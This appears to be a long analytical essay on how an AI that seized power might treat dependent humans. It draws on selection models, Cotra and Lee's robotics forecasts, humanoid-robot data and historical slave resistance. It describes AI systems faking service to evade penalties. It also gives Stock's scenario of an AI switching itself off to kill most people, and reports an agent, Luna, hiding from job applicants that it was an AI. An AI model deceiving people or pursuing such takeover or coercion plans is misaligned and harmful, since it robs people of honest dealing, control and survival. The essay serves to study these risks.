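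where n is growth without AI, G is the good that helpful activity does, D is the damage from selfish activity, and E is people's exposure to AI, which rises with the number of copies per person. If exposure has no upper limit, people survive in the long run only if f is above D/(G + D). If it has a limit, the required share is somewhat lower. Suppose helpful activity does twice as much good as selfish activity does harm. The required share is then one third, and in the example the AI falls below it when self-repair passes about 18 per cent of human help. Between 18 and 53 per cent, AI continues to serve people to some extent while their numbers dwindle to nothing, provided that it can outgrow them without their help.

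### How AI would outgrow its need for help

A lineage might invest in its own repairs instead of serving people in return for their help. In the example, each unit of resources spent on service brings 10 units of restoration. Once a unit spent on private repair capacity brings more than 10, selection favours switching completely, and service drops to zero at once rather than declining gradually as before.

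Growth in the number of copies can have the same effect, even if the technology does not improve and people try as hard as before. If people can provide only a fixed total amount of restoration, each copy gets less as the copies multiply. Suppose self-repair starts at 5 per cent of human help, so that the lineage serves people about 45 per cent of the time. When there are eleven times as many copies, self-repair amounts to 55 per cent of the human help each can expect, and the lineage stops serving people.

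However, people may stop checking which AI systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits from the result whether or not they took part. Lo and Zhao show that if the benefit is shared equally, those who check lose ground to those who don't until nobody checks. If checkers keep some extra benefit for themselves, the habit can survive, but only if enough people have it to begin with. In their model, checking is an inherited trait, which would take centuries to spread or die out. Budgets and elections would change things much faster, so this part is better read as a familiar free-rider problem than as a forecast about human evolution.

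The same method gives an estimate of how many people would keep the ability to live without AI. Suppose that independence reduces a person's reproductive success by 30 per cent in normal times, and that in 3 per cent of human generations AI fails so badly that only independent people have children. Selection then favours independence in one person in ten. If AI became ten times more reliable, the figure would fall to one in a hundred. More reliable AI would therefore leave fewer people able to live without it, which is the trap that Hendrycks and colleagues describe qualitatively.

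### When neither side can leave

AI's complete dependence on human repairs does protect people in the model, though not in the way Butler imagined. If an AI lineage cannot restore itself at all, and human help shrinks with the population, AI cannot drive humanity to extinction. It may still do great harm. In one simulation, people decline as AI multiplies, until too few are left to repair it and it collapses at the next shocks. The human population then recovers, and the same catastrophe happens again.

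Partial dependence leads to a race. A growing human population can offer more help, which makes serving people more worthwhile and so helps the population grow further. A shrinking one has the opposite effect. People won this race within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 simulated histories with the same starting point. Much depended on luck. AI suffered five shocks in the first human generation of one history that went well, but only one in a history that went badly. The five early shocks slowed the growth of AI long enough for people to become more useful to it.

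People may hope to ensure in advance that AI serves them by controlling which systems multiply, but Lo and Zhao find that penalising selfish AI works only within limits. In one example, people misjudge a tenth of systems, serving people takes 10 per cent of an AI's resources, and pretending to serve them takes 15 per cent. Penalties between about 12 and 56 per cent favour real service. Below that range, selfish AI does best. Above it, AI that fakes service does best, because an honest AI risks too heavy a penalty by mistake.

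Once people lose control, the effect of earlier penalties wears off. Suppose service takes 5 per cent of an AI's resources, people help all systems alike, and fifty AI generations pass in one human generation. The ratio of systems that always serve people to selfish ones then falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value in one human generation. If people still make repairs and favour the AI that serves them, change can be far slower. In three simulated cases, AI behaved much better throughout the first human generation than it would in the long run, and its behaviour typically took 12 to 45 human generations to settle. Decent treatment in the early decades of AI rule would therefore be weak evidence of how AI would treat people later.

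### How far the model applies to a ruler

Two of its assumptions matter especially for subjugated people. The first is that copies in a lineage act independently, which lets the lineage mix service with selfishness. A single ruler's copies might instead act together, in which case selection favours either complete service or none. With the numbers used above and perfect human judgement, a unified AI serves people fully until self-repair reaches about 16 per cent of human help, and then stops serving them.

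The second assumption is that people choose freely whom to restore. An AI ruler could threaten its technicians into repairing it however it behaved. That amounts to setting s at one half, and at that value selection favours no service at all. Dependence helps people only while they can refuse to make repairs. Thompson's payment in advance has the same weakness.

Lo and Zhao do not offer their thresholds as forecasts. Nobody knows how often AI systems will suffer shocks that only outside help can repair, and the model does not include a proper economy. To test how demanding the conditions are, they drew 400,000 random combinations from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming no self-repair. AI served people enough for long-run survival in 2.4 per cent of them. With a 20 per cent reward for good behaviour, the figure rose to 36 per cent, and with four of the ranges made more favourable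 together, it reached 99.7 per cent. These percentages describe the chosen ranges, not the real world, but they suggest that an AI's need for repairs is a much weaker protection than regular payment, which subjugated people would have little means to provide.

### People as a backup

An AI that could manage its own repairs might still want insurance against a disaster that disabled its machines but left living things unharmed. *Living with AGI* (funnyfranco, 2025), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the old suggestion that humans could serve as a backup and describes a society based on it. Humans in that society would be the last line of defence, useful for their general intelligence and ability to improvise.

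The essay argues that the AI would keep few humans, since a small population uses fewer resources and poses less of a threat. It would also keep them happy, because comfortable people are more reliable than terrified ones. Shaping their upbringing would be safer than altering their genes, which could have unpredictable results. After a few generations, people would fear losing their comforts and be unable to imagine another life. The essay calls this a second Garden of Eden, with no forbidden fruit because nobody would want any.

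Control over reproduction is the weak point of this arrangement. To keep the population small, the AI would have to restrict who could have children. According to the essay, this would provoke resistance that even careful conditioning might not remove. The AI could allow selected people to have children, try to engineer away the desire for them, or decide that the caretakers were more trouble than they were worth.

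The essay calls the scenario highly speculative, and its author does not believe it. Dependent humans would also make a poor backup, because if a disaster stopped the machines, people who relied on them for food would die before they could repair anything. A useful backup would need its own farms, tools and technical knowledge, and the confidence to act without instructions. These would also allow people to live without the AI or rebel against it, so an AI would struggle to keep the same people both docile and capable of looking after the machines.

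The caretakers would have leverage only after a disaster, when refusing to help might destroy the AI. At any other time, the AI could dispose of them and lose only its insurance against disaster. The essay admits that the AI would probably have its own backup systems too, which makes this insurance even less valuable.

### Servants who think they are masters

In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock argues that a superintelligence would not need to enslave people, because they already do what it would want. He imagines a moderately clever AI listing what it wants, and jokes that people are already doing all of it. The AI would like more power stations, more memory and as many advanced chips as possible. It would want people to mine rare earths, which is too messy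 a job for robots, and to install sensors everywhere, carry their phones with them and hand over control of their weapons. To avoid a revolt, it would let them think all this was their own idea.

Stock's claim is a good reason to doubt that AI would begin its rule by force. While people want to build what an AI wants built, threats would only slow them down. But the comparison doesn't establish that people are servants now. They build data centres for pay, profit or national advantage, and they could stop if those reasons disappeared. The claim would be tested only when people and AI wanted different things, for example when a town needed electricity that a data centre was using. If the AI could not then get its way without force, it would have to give in or coerce people.

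Stock also describes how an AI could get rid of its servants. It would spend a hundred years making itself indispensable by running transport, commerce, factories and homes, and by becoming people's teacher, friend and lover. Then it would switch itself off everywhere. Food would run out, and within months 95 per cent of people would be dead. The rest would have no seeds, no tools and no knowledge of farming. Since nobody would know whom to blame, hardly anyone would damage the machines, and the AI could later restart them and hunt down the survivors.

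Stock doesn't believe in such doomsday scenarios, and the death toll is his guess. But his story illustrates unequal dependence well, because the AI can leave and come back while people cannot leave at all. The plan works only because the AI is by then self-sufficient, with robots that can restart a world full of idle power stations. The AI also has no obvious need for such a plan, since it could leave people alone and, on Stock's own account, would prefer to live in space.

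### Symbiosis as something to aim for

Some people regard mutual dependence between humans and AI as a goal. They worry about the opposite extreme from AI takeover, in which an AI always does what its operators want. This would give the operators enormous power, and some of them would eventually abuse it. On this view, democracies should therefore build AI that no person or faction can command, just as no minister can dictate a good university's findings or a constitutional court's rulings. Such an AI would need some aims of its own to resist capture. People would accommodate those aims, which might be as harmless as a taste for certain kinds of art, and the AI would contribute to their welfare over generations.

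Another argument is that people may have no choice. If attempts to control AI only just fail, leaving it with odd but tolerable preferences, some accommodation of this kind may be the best outcome still available.

An AI able to resist a would-be dictator could probably resist an electorate too. People who could not overrule it would be subjugated, however well it treated them. Supporters of symbiosis answer that people would freely go along with the AI's aims in return for what they got. But their cooperation would be free only if they could refuse and still feed themselves.

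Lo and Zhao's results suggest that such a partnership would not stay balanced on its own. It would last only if people kept rewarding AI that served them, rather than AI that only seemed to, and if the AI still had some use for the reward. A society that wanted to be able to leave would also have to maintain farms, clinics and power stations that could run without AI, and train people to work in them. That expense would become harder to defend the longer the AI worked perfectly.

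## How long an AI would need human workers

If AI systems seized power tomorrow, they would still need people to mine ore, make chips and keep the power stations running. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to outgrow that need quickly, whereas Thompson describes a ruler that taxes its subjects forever. Both could be right about different periods. How long an AI would need human workers depends largely on how soon machines could do all the work.

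### What self-sufficient AI would require

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In January 2026 she proposed a milestone for this change in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died, with the chips, factories, power stations and robots it had at that moment.

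Just staying switched on would take constant physical work, because power lines fail and buildings decay. Growing would take more. For a while the AIs could rewrite their software so that more copies fitted on the same chips, but after that they would need new hardware. With today's technology, their robots would have to:

1. mine very pure quartz, which comes from a few specialised mines;
2. make it into silicon wafers;
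3. etch chips into the wafers with lithography machines;
4. construct buildings to house the chips;
5. build new sources of power.

In the longer term, the AIs would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, cope with the heat and pollution from their industry, and protect themselves against dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can knock out power grids.

Even if an AI knew how to build power stations with robots, it would still need human workers until those robots existed. Cotra doubts that this delay would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers would race to automate, and an AI company could take over any stage of production that lagged behind. This is more plausible for a chip designer than for a quartz mine.

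An AI could rule people before it was self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it could plausibly take over the world and keep control while humans still did key physical tasks, and it might manipulate or coerce them into building what it lacked.

A self-sufficient AI could survive killing everyone, but at first people would still be useful to it. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds for any industry:

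- *Adequacy*: machines can produce at least something with no humans involved.
- *Parity*: losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people.
- *Supremacy*: output would rise if the people left, because their help is no longer worth the trouble and the food.

No major industry can yet run even adequately without human workers. If nobody could do any farm work, combine harvesters would sit idle and everyone would starve.

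In an invented example, an AI that had just reached adequacy might produce 5 per cent as much alone as it did with human help, so killing its workers would reduce its output by 95 per cent. The claim that humans are never the most efficient means to anything becomes true only at supremacy, so a selfish ruler would have most reason to keep people working between adequacy and supremacy. It might keep them a little longer than it had to. Cotra expects a period in which nobody can tell how replaceable the last human workers are, and an AI that wrongly judged it could do without them would die.

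Cotra expects AI to pass these thresholds in AI research before it passes them in producing chips and power. She thinks AI systems may already be close to adequacy in research, and could reach parity a couple of years after that and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need, and the remaining work would mostly be building enough robots.

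### Ten years or fifty

In 2026 Asterisk published a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics for *Understanding AI*. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance of one existing within twenty years below 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Neither forecast comes from a formal model.

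Once someone builds a robot with all the abilities of a human body, Lee expects it to take another ten to twenty years before there are 100 million to a billion affordable ones. He bases this on machines he has reported on. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled Starship robots delivered lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are not everywhere, and he suspects that maintenance and thin profits held them back. Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99 per cent of situations correctly ten years ago, but the remaining 1 per cent took far longer than people expected.

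Cotra leans towards the view that today's humanoid robots are of little use because of their AI rather than their bodies. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful, and the number of robots would become the main limit on robot labour.

Lee puts more weight on the advantages of human bodies. Robots can dance fairly easily, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force, and a human hand is full of touch sensors. A human body also lasts for decades and heals when cut. A robot that has to return to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor will never pay for itself. Lee thinks steel and plastic may be unable to match the human body, just as engineers have built airliners but nothing that can land on a branch like a bird. Cotra replies that a superintelligence might skip humanoid robots and design tiny, partly biological machines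 that copy themselves. Lee grants that enough clever AIs would probably find some solution, but says it might take them decades.

They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind the machines and the textbooks, everyone else might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know the quirks of particular machines. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on that knowledge by then, since chip production is holding back the whole AI industry and automating it would be very profitable. If they haven't, she says, a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

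Lee's examples show how slowly human engineers have brought robots into everyday use. Cotra's forecast assumes that AIs much cleverer than people will do the engineering, and Lee's examples are weaker evidence about that. But Cotra has no example of such engineering to cite, so the disagreement is largely about how much intelligence can speed up physical work.

### Workers with cameras and earpieces

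Cotra and Lee both think people could do physical work for an AI before robots can fully replace them. Workers would wear cameras, and the AI would tell them through earpieces exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He hopes people would refuse to live like that.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, described something similar in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in September 2025. He expects superintelligent AIs to begin by using the human economy and paying millions of people to work in special economic zones. Someone who knew nothing about construction could point a phone at the job, and the AI would explain which part went where. Kokotajlo calls such a worker a "moist robot". Meanwhile the AIs would buy car factories and convert them to make robots,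 which need similar parts and materials. Each generation of robots would help build more factories. He bases his upper limit for the speed of this growth on grass, which doubles every few weeks on sunlight and a little water.

The workers Kokotajlo describes are paid and not threatened, but the same equipment would suit forced labour very well. Masters have usually relied on their workers' skills. A skilled electrician is hard to replace and can quietly do a job badly, but almost any able-bodied person could replace a worker who only follows instructions. The camera would also show the AI how hard each person was working, which the employer in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model cannot see.

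Some factories already use AI to check human work. Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026) describes a Hyundai plant that opened in Singapore in 2023, where robots do about half of the tasks. Robot dogs followed the human workers and filmed them. An AI compared the footage with a model of the correct procedure and raised the alarm if someone made a mistake.

### How few people would be enough

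Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand people could keep a large AI population going, with millions of robots doing nearly all the work and humans doing what the robots couldn't. Lee thinks the number would be far higher, probably in the tens of millions. People climb telephone poles to replace cables and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them. If an AI needs ore from a mine in Chile and a robot there gets stuck, someone has to be at that mine. Even if robots could do 99 per cent of every job, people would still be needed near every place where the other 1 per cent came up.

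Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Suppose the figure is 30 million. Automating 99 per cent of their work would still leave enough for 300,000 people, even if they lost no time travelling between sites. Machines would have to do 99.99 per cent of the work to reduce the number to 3,000. To reach that point within ten years, the number of people needed would have to fall by about 60 per cent every year. Lee's experience with self-driving cars suggests that the last fractions of a per cent would be the slowest to automate.

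The number of workers an AI needs affects how it could take over and who would be safe afterwards. Cotra points out that once thousands or hundreds of people are enough, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could keep an AI running. An AI that needed 30 million workers would have to govern something like a country, with schools, hospitals and police. If it needed only 3,000, it could house them in one small town and might find that many volunteers. Everyone else would then lose whatever protection their usefulness had given them, even before the AI was self-sufficient.

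The count of human workers an AI would need has to include the people who feed and clothe the workers and give them medical care. This may not add many people, since an AI that could nearly run a chip plant with robots could probably run a farm with them.

### Comparative advantage and pay

The principle of comparative advantage seems to imply that people could stay employed even if AI did everything better. In this invented example, a human worker and an AI-run robot can each do two jobs.

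| | Chips tested in an hour | Filters cleaned in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 60 | 12 |
| Person | 3 | 6 |

The robot is better at both tasks, but each filter it cleans takes the time it needs to test five chips, while the person gives up only half a test per filter. If the person spends an hour cleaning six filters, the robot saves half an hour and tests 30 more chips. If each test is worth $1, that hour of cleaning is worth $30 to the AI, and the person could have earned only $3 by testing chips. Any wage between $3 and $30 leaves both better off.

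The wage can be this high only because robots are scarce. Suppose the AI can now build and run as many extra robots as it likes for $4 an hour each. An extra robot can clean the six filters in half an hour, so the AI will not pay a person more than $2 to do it. A test now costs the AI about 7 cents, so the person could earn only 20 cents an hour testing chips. Comparative advantage still holds, because people still do best by cleaning filters. But someone who needs to earn $8 an hour to pay for food and housing will starve.

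People could keep working for one another, and some customers will always prefer a human musician or nurse. But people would still face the bidding war for land and energy that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The principle also doesn't guarantee that the stronger party will trade. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia might gain more by seizing Sylvania's land. If robots are still scarce and the wage is $10 an hour, the AI gains $20 from each hour of the person's work. But if it could earn $25 in that hour by running machines with the land and electricity that keep the person alive, it would do better to take those resources. It could also force the person to work without wages. If food and shelter cost $8 per hour of work and guards cost another $1, forced labour is $1 cheaper than the wage. The AI would prefer to trade only if using force would cause it some loss, such as from retaliation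 or sabotage.

### Humanoid robots in late 2026

Output of humanoid robots is growing quickly. International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* put worldwide shipments in 2025 at 13,317. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of Chinese shipments for 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000, as Liao (2026) reported in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*.

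ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists shipment counts for the first half of 2026 that range from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. One difficulty in counting is that firms disagree on whether a robot with a human-like torso on wheels is a humanoid.

If factories ship 50,000 robots in 2026 and output doubles every year, the total will pass 100 million, the lower end of Lee's range, in 2036, or in 2033 if output triples every year. The research firm Smart Analytics Global expects annual output to grow more slowly, from 60,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*. At that rate, the total would reach 100 million in 2039. These dates assume that no robots wear out and that growth continues for a decade or so. Converting car factories, as Kokotajlo imagines,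 could bring the dates forward.

Most of these robots do not yet do the kind of work an AI would need. According to Counterpoint figures reported in *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), entertainment accounted for 33.6 per cent of them in the first half of 2026, research and data collection for 27 per cent, and guiding visitors in public places for 19 per cent. Manufacturing accounted for 12.8 per cent, or about 2,800 robots, and logistics for 4.9 per cent. In the third quarter most of the growth came from services such as shops and theme parks, while factories and warehouses were still mainly running trials.

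The trials show robots doing single tasks well. At a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, about a dozen Kuavo robots load parts with a success rate above 98 per cent, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes the G2, a robot that works on seat-belt parts faster than a person did. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* examines a Figure 02 robot that spent eleven months placing sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina.

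| Robot | Task | Time per part or cycle | Time for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuavo | Loading bearing parts | 35–40 seconds | About 15 seconds |
| G2 | Tapping holes in seat-belt parts | As little as 12.9 seconds | About 18 seconds |
| Figure 02 | Placing sheet-metal parts | About 50 seconds | Not published |

In another trial, the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. These figures come mostly from the companies involved, which chose the tasks. The BMW robot did the same job for all eleven months, in a space prepared for it. When a part or its position changes, humanoids slow down or stop. The head of a company whose robots handle fabric in garment factories told Xinhua that they perform individual steps well but cannot run a whole production process without people. City News Service reports that humanoids are at least eight years away from welding, painting and fitting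 wiring in car plants.

The evidence on robots' hardware and intelligence mostly supports Cotra. Reuters (2026) interviewed half a dozen executives and researchers for *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job*, and they said that China's robots have excellent hardware but lack the intelligence for general work. At a training centre in southern China, people wearing headsets guide robots through tasks such as sorting crates and making coffee. A novice trainer might need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, while an experienced trainer might need 50.

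Robot makers are short of training data. According to City News Service, training a general model would take tens of millions of hours of real robot activity, but only about 500,000 hours exist. Some companies therefore buy recordings of human movement instead. *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026) describes a staffing app that pays people to wear a camera while they do housework. These people are already helping to train systems that may replace them, though they do it by choice and for pay.

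Robot hands are improving as well. AgiLink, a Chinese firm, has made more than 15,000 dexterous robot hands and sells one with touch sensors over its whole surface, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*. Such sensors partly address the complaint that robots lack a sense of touch, but robots also need the skill to use them.

Lee's worry about durability is harder to dismiss. A small Unitree G1 sells for $13,500, but Centrum.cz cites a study that puts a working humanoid system at 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech crowns (very roughly $100,000 to $230,000), with a fall to about 1.3 million crowns projected by 2030. Before electricity and repairs, a $100,000 robot would cost $80 an hour if it lasted only the 1,250 hours that the BMW robot worked, and $5 an hour if it lasted 20,000 hours. Batteries are another limit, since several leading models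 run for only about four hours on a charge.

### Chip plants

Chip plants matter to an AI, and Samsung, one of the world's largest chipmakers, plans to automate its factories worldwide fully or almost fully by 2030, according to Vedomosti, citing Bloomberg. Humanoid robots would work on the assembly lines, and AI agents would replace the foremen, supervising the machines and adjusting the process as it ran.

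This fits Cotra's prediction that companies will automate as fast as they can, but it is still only a plan, and it covers Samsung's factories in general, including those that assemble finished products. Lee believes most routine work in chip plants is already automated and people are there to deal with breakdowns. An assembly-line robot would not replace the engineer who comes in at night because one machine needs an unusual setting.

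### AI agents that hire people

AI systems have already begun to hire humans for physical work, on a small scale. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents search for people by skill and location and pay them for tasks. Early listings included $100 for holding a sign saying an AI had paid for it, and a request to collect a parcel from a post office. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described the site as probably a gimmick.

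In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined all 303 tasks publicly listed on 20 February. About a third came through channels meant for software, and the median pay was $25 per worker. The site then claimed 539,000 registered workers, and the tasks had drawn 50,953 applications, or about 168 each. Of the 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 listed no hired worker.

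In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) studied 779 tasks from a snapshot taken at the end of May. Nearly half required action in the physical world. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779. Only 72 were labelled as posted by an agent or bot, though a person may have been behind those posts too. Two rival sites were almost empty. By December, RentAHuman claimed more than 787,000 profiles in *Hire humans for any task*. So far, plenty of people are willing to take instructions from software, but there is very little work for them.

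Andon Labs, an AI safety company, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a lease on a shop in San Francisco and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Luna did not always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked, because it thought that knowing this would put good candidates off.

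In August 2026 Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and acted only after Andon Labs told it to look up its rules. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. The shop has not made a profit.

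Luna was a more forgetful and more lenient employer than most people would be. But it runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer among the strongest models, so its mistakes are weak evidence of what a better system would do. Its leniency is not evidence of how an AI ruler would behave, because Andon Labs legally employs the staff, guarantees their pay and can overrule Luna, protections that subjugated workers would not have.

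### Measurements that would settle the dispute

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next two or three years. The most useful measurements would be these:

- **People needed.** Cotra wants someone to map the whole industry that supports AI, from mines to chip plants and power stations, and count how many people could vanish without affecting the AI systems. Repeating the count each year would show whether the number was falling by 60 per cent a year or by 5.
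- **Useful work.** The robot maker AgiBot has proposed a unit called the Worken, which PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* describes. It multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work on their own and by their output relative to a benchmark. The Kuavo robots ran for about 1,000 hours in a year and handled 60,000 parts. A skilled worker taking 15 seconds a part would need 250 hours for that, so if the 1,000 hours are the total for all of them, their year comes to about six weeks of one person's work.
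- **Repairs.** Lee would look at what a robot costs and how easily someone can mend it. Working hours between breakdowns would be a good measure, as long as it included the hours that people spend on maintenance.
- **Hands and adaptability.** Cotra would like to see a graph of how fast robot hands are improving, and tests of how well robots cope when something in their surroundings changes. If general-purpose robotics stood still for the next couple of years, she would push her forecast back.
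- **The type of robot.** Lee expects companies to prefer cheap specialised machines, with a person to carry parts to them and fix them. If robotics advanced quickly but factories bought few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people still had an essential role. Cotra would count any automation, whatever the robot looked like.

Lee has said a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments in 2026 look like the beginning of such a rise, but robots that greet theme park visitors do not reduce the number of people an AI needs. A more direct test would be to keep everyone out of a working chip plant or power station for a month and record what stopped. Lee's case would be much weaker if the plant ran normally. If it stopped within days, the causes would show which workers an AI ruler would have to keep.

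## Whether subjugated humans could resist

The workers an AI ruler could not replace would have some power over it, because it would be harmed if they stopped working. Everyone else would need another way to resist, such as leaving, revolting or siding with a rival AI. A ruler safe from one of these might still be vulnerable to another.

| Method | What it needs | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
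| Refusing work | Work that the AI needs, and enough food to outlast it | Machines can do the work, or threats force people back to it |
| Leaving | Somewhere to go, and the means to live there | The AI can find anyone anywhere, or has taken the land |
| Revolt | Secrecy, large numbers, and opponents who are weak, distracted or unwilling to shoot | The AI hears every plan and its police are machines |
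| Alliance with a rival AI | AIs in conflict that gain from human help | The AIs make peace, one of them wins, or human help no longer matters |

### Refusing to work

A strike against an AI ruler would be a contest over who could hold out longer. Suppose a power station can run for 60 days without its repair crews. If the strikers have food for 90 days, the AI must bargain with them or force them back to work, but if they have food for only 20, it can wait. In Thompson's model, people can withhold their output and live at subsistence level. This assumes that they control their own food, so it would not apply to people who relied on an AI to run the farms.

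Strikes by indispensable workers can succeed quickly. In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China to keep out the coronavirus. The government then closed all but three border checkpoints. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth (2020) argues that governments find it hard to break such strikes without a public backlash. An AI ruler might not care about a backlash, but it would care if a strike cut off its electricity.

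As machines took over more jobs, fewer people could seriously harm an AI by striking. The last few thousand essential workers still could, but the AI could guard such a small group closely, or treat its members well enough that they ignored everyone else's complaints.

### Rulers who do not need people's work

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful institutions lose their reason to care about people once they no longer need their work. It draws a comparison with countries rich in natural resources, where a government funded by oil can neglect its citizens, while one that depends on taxes from their work has a reason to invest in them. If AI did nearly all the work, every government could raise revenue without depending on its people.

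Drago and Laine expect the change to begin in large companies. A firm first stops hiring junior staff, because AI does their work more cheaply. It then lays off the juniors it has and later their managers, until only the top executives remain. A few boards eventually replace the executives too. Competition drives the process, as in Kulveit and colleagues' account. Regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow it down. Drago and Laine also think robots are further off than AI that can do office work, so electricians would keep their bargaining power longer than accountants.

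The argument is mainly about human rulers, but it applies at least as strongly to a misaligned AI, which would have no voters to answer to. The comparison with oil states is suggestive but not conclusive, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and its government has continued to look after its citizens. Institutions can outlast the economic reasons for them, although an AI that had seized power would presumably have overridden them. Drago and Laine do not think the outcome is inevitable. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, spread control of AI widely, and strengthen democratic institutions, all of which would have to happen before a takeover.

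A ruler that needs its workers also has to put down protests and strikes without killing too many of the people involved. In the interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that conquerors usually spare most of a population because the people are much of what makes the territory valuable. An AI that had no use for human workers would not have that reason for restraint.

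### Leaving

Enslaved people in the French Caribbean ran away far more often than they rebelled. According to *Slave uprisings in french colonies* (2022), a history from the French national library, most runaways left alone and stayed away only briefly. Escape probably acted as a safety valve that made revolts less likely.

Some runaways, known as maroons, formed lasting communities. The largest, Palmares in north-eastern Brazil, survived from about 1605 to 1695. Genovese explains in *From Rebellion to Revolution* that Palmares grew up while the Dutch and the Portuguese were fighting each other for the region, and that its people lived in scattered settlements, so they could regroup when soldiers destroyed one. Palmares fell after its people had gathered their forces in a single stronghold.

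Maroons grew their own yams, beans and squash, but they rarely if ever made all the cloth, tools and guns they needed, so they had to trade with or raid the society they had left. Many also had to make terms with it. In 1678 the Portuguese offered Palmares freedom and land if it would return new runaways and help suppress revolts. Its chief sought peace, but a group of younger men rejected the agreement, killed him and went on fighting. Where maroons accepted such treaties, as in Jamaica, they secured their own freedom by blocking the escape of others. An AI could make a similar offer to a free human settlement.

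An AI could probably find runaways much more easily than the Portuguese could. In Patel's interview, the researcher Carl Shulman says that an AI with complete military control could track people down with satellites and other sensors. It might not try if it had no use for their labour. But then their departure would put no pressure on it, unlike flight to a rival AI in Thompson's model. The AI could also still take the land they had fled to.

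### Why most slave revolts failed

Historians have identified more than 100 armed rebellions by enslaved people in the Americas and about as many plots that never got started, according to BnF. Most rebellions involved a few dozen people. Only about fifteen involved at least 1,000, and nearly half of those took place in the French colony of Saint-Domingue (now Haiti) between 1791 and 1793.

Genovese lists conditions that made large revolts more likely, including big estates, absent owners and quarrels among the masters. Estates in the Caribbean and Brazil held 100 to 200 people on average, which made it easier to organise. In the United States, half of enslaved people lived on farms and another quarter on plantations with fifty people or fewer. Revolt was also more likely where enslaved people were the majority. They made up 90 per cent of the population in British Guiana, but in most of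 the American South they were a minority surrounded by armed whites, who could also call on the federal army. Genovese argues that enslaved people there came to see revolt as suicidal and put their effort into surviving as a people.

He does not take this as consent, and quiet among humans under AI rule would not necessarily mean consent either. Extreme suffering does not reliably cause revolt. A governor of the Cape Verde Islands estimated that drought and famine had killed almost 4,000 enslaved people there, yet no revolt followed. Some of the greatest revolts came when conditions were improving and people had begun to expect more.

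Rebels also had trouble trusting one another. *Why didn't slaves revolt more often during the Middle Passage?* (Marcum and Skarbek, 2014) considers the captives on ships crossing the Atlantic. Every captive would have gained from overthrowing the crew, but anyone who joined a plot risked torture and death, so each had a reason to leave the danger to others. According to PsyPost's *The collective action problem helps explain lack of revolts*, the researchers examined data on 5,946 voyages between 1750 and 1775.

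On land, informers could sometimes win their freedom by betraying a plot. The risk of betrayal grows quickly with the number of plotters. If each member independently has a 1 per cent chance of giving the plot away, a group of 70 has about an even chance of keeping it secret, and a group of 300 has about a 5 per cent chance. If surveillance raised each person's risk to 5 per cent, even a group of 14 would have only about an even chance. Under an AI that listened to most conversations, rebels would find it very hard to gather enough people without being discovered.

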